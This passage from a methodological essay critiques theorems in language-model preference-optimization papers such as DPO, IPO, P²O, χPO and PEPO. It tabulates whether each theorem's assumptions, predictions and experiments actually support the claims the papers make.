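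It is easy to find papers on preference losses that claim more than their theorems prove. Pipano and colleagues write in their introduction that some penalties "provably hedge against probability displacement". But they have shown only that a condition is necessary, and meeting a necessary condition does not guarantee protection against displacement.

Proximal Preference Optimization (P²O) is a stronger case. One results table by Liu and colleagues has a column headed "multi-epoch safe", with ticks for their two methods and crosses for the baselines. In the same table, IPO drifted marginally less from the reference model than P²O (0.865 against 0.871), and DPO ranked slightly more pairs correctly than P²O (56.0% against 54.7%). The measurements therefore do not explain which methods get a tick. Liu and colleagues also say that their two methods took the top two places in all nine tests, but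 in one of them DPO scored 77% and P²O 63%.

The theory behind the word "safe" also has a gap. Liu and colleagues state that if the probability of every answer in the data changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence from the model at the start of the batch is at most about ε²/(1 − ε), which is 0.026 at ε = 0.15. But the proof assumes this range holds for every possible answer, not just those in the data. Suppose the answers in the data have a total probability of 2%, and none of their probabilities change, while two other answers go from 49% each to 97% and 1%. The stated condition holds, but the KL divergence is 0.62.

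Papers that mainly report experiments do this too. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the ASFT loss is never smaller than the ORPO loss, and infer that minimising ASFT "automatically minimizes" ORPO. This would suggest that ASFT is at least as good. After ASFT scored lower, they wrote that the result "aligns with" the same inequality, because optimising an upper bound appears less effective. Since the inequality is compatible with either outcome, it did not predict the one that occurred.

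The critique has limits. Readers can't tell from a theorem why its author included it, and Pipano and colleagues disclosed the weakness in their condition themselves. A result that doesn't fit its own paper's experiments may still be useful as an analysis of a simple case that others can extend. Formal claims are also easier to refute than a vague claim that a method is "stable". Critics can trace the mistake in Adam's proof, the impossible objective behind ComPO and the gap in P²O's KL bound to specific lines.

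Lipton's anecdote shows what one experienced researcher believed about reviewers, which is weak evidence of what they actually reward. Papers can be accepted without a guarantee, as SimPO and the search by Lu and colleagues were in 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Finding out how often reviewers ask for theory, or question its relevance, would mean reading their reviews and comparing submitted drafts with the published versions.

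### Four questions about each theorem

Examining what a theorem contributes to its paper is more productive than guessing why it was included. The next table answers four questions about each of eight of the results already explained.

| Result | Do the experiments meet the assumptions? | Does it separate the method from its baseline? | Did anyone measure the predicted quantity? | Could the experiment have gone against it? |
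|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO equivalence | No: most answers are never compared | No: it gives DPO and RLHF the same optimum | Partly: reward and KL on film reviews | No: incomplete training can explain any gap |
| IPO's finite target | Yes in the three-answer test, no in language models | Yes | Yes: probabilities, and later KL | Yes |
| χPO's bound | No: the answers had another source, and most runs changed the loss | Yes: DPO has a worse lower bound | Partly: win rate stands in for reward | In direction, but not in size |
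| PEPO's bound | No: it needs a finite table and many more models | Partly: from DPO more clearly than from χPO | Partly: win rate stands in for reward | No: the bound permits any result |
| CHES | Partly: short runs, but on real networks | Yes: it ranks pairs differently from other similarity measures | Yes: change in log-probability | Yes |
| SquaredPO's condition | No: it concerns exact optima | No: the answer depends on how one writes the KL divergence | Yes: change in log-probability | No: the condition is only necessary |
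| ComPO's convergence | No: the assumed objective generally cannot exist | No | No: nobody can calculate it | No |
| P²O's convergence | No: clipping makes the loss non-smooth | Only by comparing upper bounds | No: the tests report accuracy and KL | Not the theorem, but a companion formula did miss |

Almost every result relies on assumptions that are unrealistic, at least for language models, but this alone does not discredit them. CHES wrongly treats hidden states as free parameters, yet it still ranked groups of training pairs correctly. The DPO equivalence does not distinguish DPO from RLHF, but this is not a flaw, because it was meant to show that the two share an optimum.

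The last column matters more. The IPO and CHES results both predict the direction of an effect that an experimenter can measure without a judge, so experiments could have contradicted them. IPO could have drifted from its reference model as far as DPO did, and the CHES ranking could have been wrong. SquaredPO's experiments also measured the right quantity, but they would not have contradicted the condition even if SquaredPO's preferred answers had lost as much probability as DPO's.

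P²O counts a failed prediction as support for its theory. In their theoretical section, Liu and colleagues say that their formula for the number of steps per batch explains why three steps work best and five cause a collapse, but the formula's optimum is the 6.7 steps mentioned earlier. The convergence theorem played no part, because it concerns gradient steps of a fixed size on a smooth loss, and the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a changing learning rate.

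### Deriving, explaining and certifying

How much these failures matter depends on what the theorem is for. One use is to derive a loss. The algebra behind DPO, IPO and χPO produced formulas that people could test, and each loss can then be judged by its results. Losses can also be found by search, but Lu and colleagues needed about 100 training runs to find ones roughly as good as DPO, and they started from losses that people had derived. Their best-known discovery blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss.

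A derivation can also suggest which data to use. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that the usual ways of choosing a rejected answer, such as taking the one with the lowest rating, lack "a full theoretical justification". They show that the DPO loss also arises from estimating a normalising constant with the rejected answer as the only sample. Estimates improve when the samples have high implicit reward, so their method picks rejected answers with probability proportional to e raised to the implicit reward. A candidate whose implicit reward is 2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be picked.

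Chen and colleagues report that the rule beat existing methods on popular benchmarks, but their proof doesn't fully justify using it offline. They prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased when the preferred answer comes from a distribution that changes with the model during training. Offline, the preferred answer is fixed, and the method takes a single sampling step through a fixed pool of candidates. Their advice also conflicts with the theory of Razin and colleagues, who expect displacement from the pairs that Chen and colleagues favour, those in which the rejected answer closely resembles the preferred one. Both derivations can be sound because they concern different quantities, but a developer has to choose between them by experiment.

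Theorems can also help explain a failure, which requires less realism. A small example can isolate a cause if the failure appears where the explanation predicts and disappears when someone removes the cause. The three-answer problem of Gopalan and colleagues passes this test, since balancing the comparison counts corrected DPO's ranking. The explanation based on the slope of DiscoPOP's loss meets only the first condition so far. The range where the loss pushes training in the wrong direction grows as β shrinks, and training failed at a small β. Nobody has removed that range and repeated the run, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

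The third use, certifying a method, is the most demanding. A theorem can assure a developer that a method will not go wrong only if its assumptions hold for the training run and its bound is small enough to rule out a bad outcome. No result in the table meets both conditions for language models. χPO's analysis is therefore more useful for some purposes than others. It led to a new loss and explains why a small β can ruin DPO, but using it to certify a billion-parameter model would require trillions of preference pairs.

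### From PEPO's win rates to its bound

Barla and colleagues treat their theorem as a guarantee and their experiments as confirmation of it. They conclude from PEPO's level win-rate curves that removing all-policy coverage from the analysis "translates into avoiding over-optimization in practice". They later add that the good results suggest the tabular setting, in which the model is a free table of probabilities, might describe real training accurately enough.

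This argument reasons from an effect to one of its possible causes. Level curves are only weak evidence for the coverage explanation, because combining several models by any rule, or making fewer updates per epoch, could also flatten a curve.

The mechanism in the theorem was probably also weak in these runs. Two models were enough for the 7-billion-parameter networks, but with two, the argument guarantees a pessimistic estimate for any given comparison only about 44% of the time. The large tests also used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, but the theorem is about answers sampled from the combined distribution.

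PEPO's lead over χPO is no easier to credit to the bounds. Barla and colleagues work out both for the tabular setting with a known data source, where both apply. With A possible answers, PEPO's bound grows in proportion to A and χPO's in proportion to √A. On the other hand, PEPO's bound depends less on coverage and on the reward range R when nobody knows the comparator's coverage coefficient C in advance. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, PEPO's is the smaller of the two only if

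A < C · e^(3R)

For C = 2 and R = 1, this means at most 40 possible answers. A language model has far more, so χPO has the stronger guarantee wherever both guarantees hold. PEPO's guarantee for unknown data sources is a theoretical advantage, but it does not imply a higher win rate.

A better test would vary coverage. In the three-answer problem where PEPO and χPO both beat DPO, the best answer made up 93% of the data and the rarest 3%. The coverage coefficient was therefore 1.08 for a model that always gives the best answer and 33 for one that always gives the rarest. A language-model version could keep good answers equally common while making other answers rarer, and compare PEPO with DPO and with a plain average of the same models. If PEPO's lead over both grew as the rare answers became rarer, coverage would be a convincing explanation. If the plain average levelled off just as well,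 the improved bound would explain little of PEPO's advantage over DPO.

Barla and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They say the most important open question their work raises is whether a guarantee can be proved for general model classes with an unknown data source. This suggests they don't think the tabular setting describes language models well enough.
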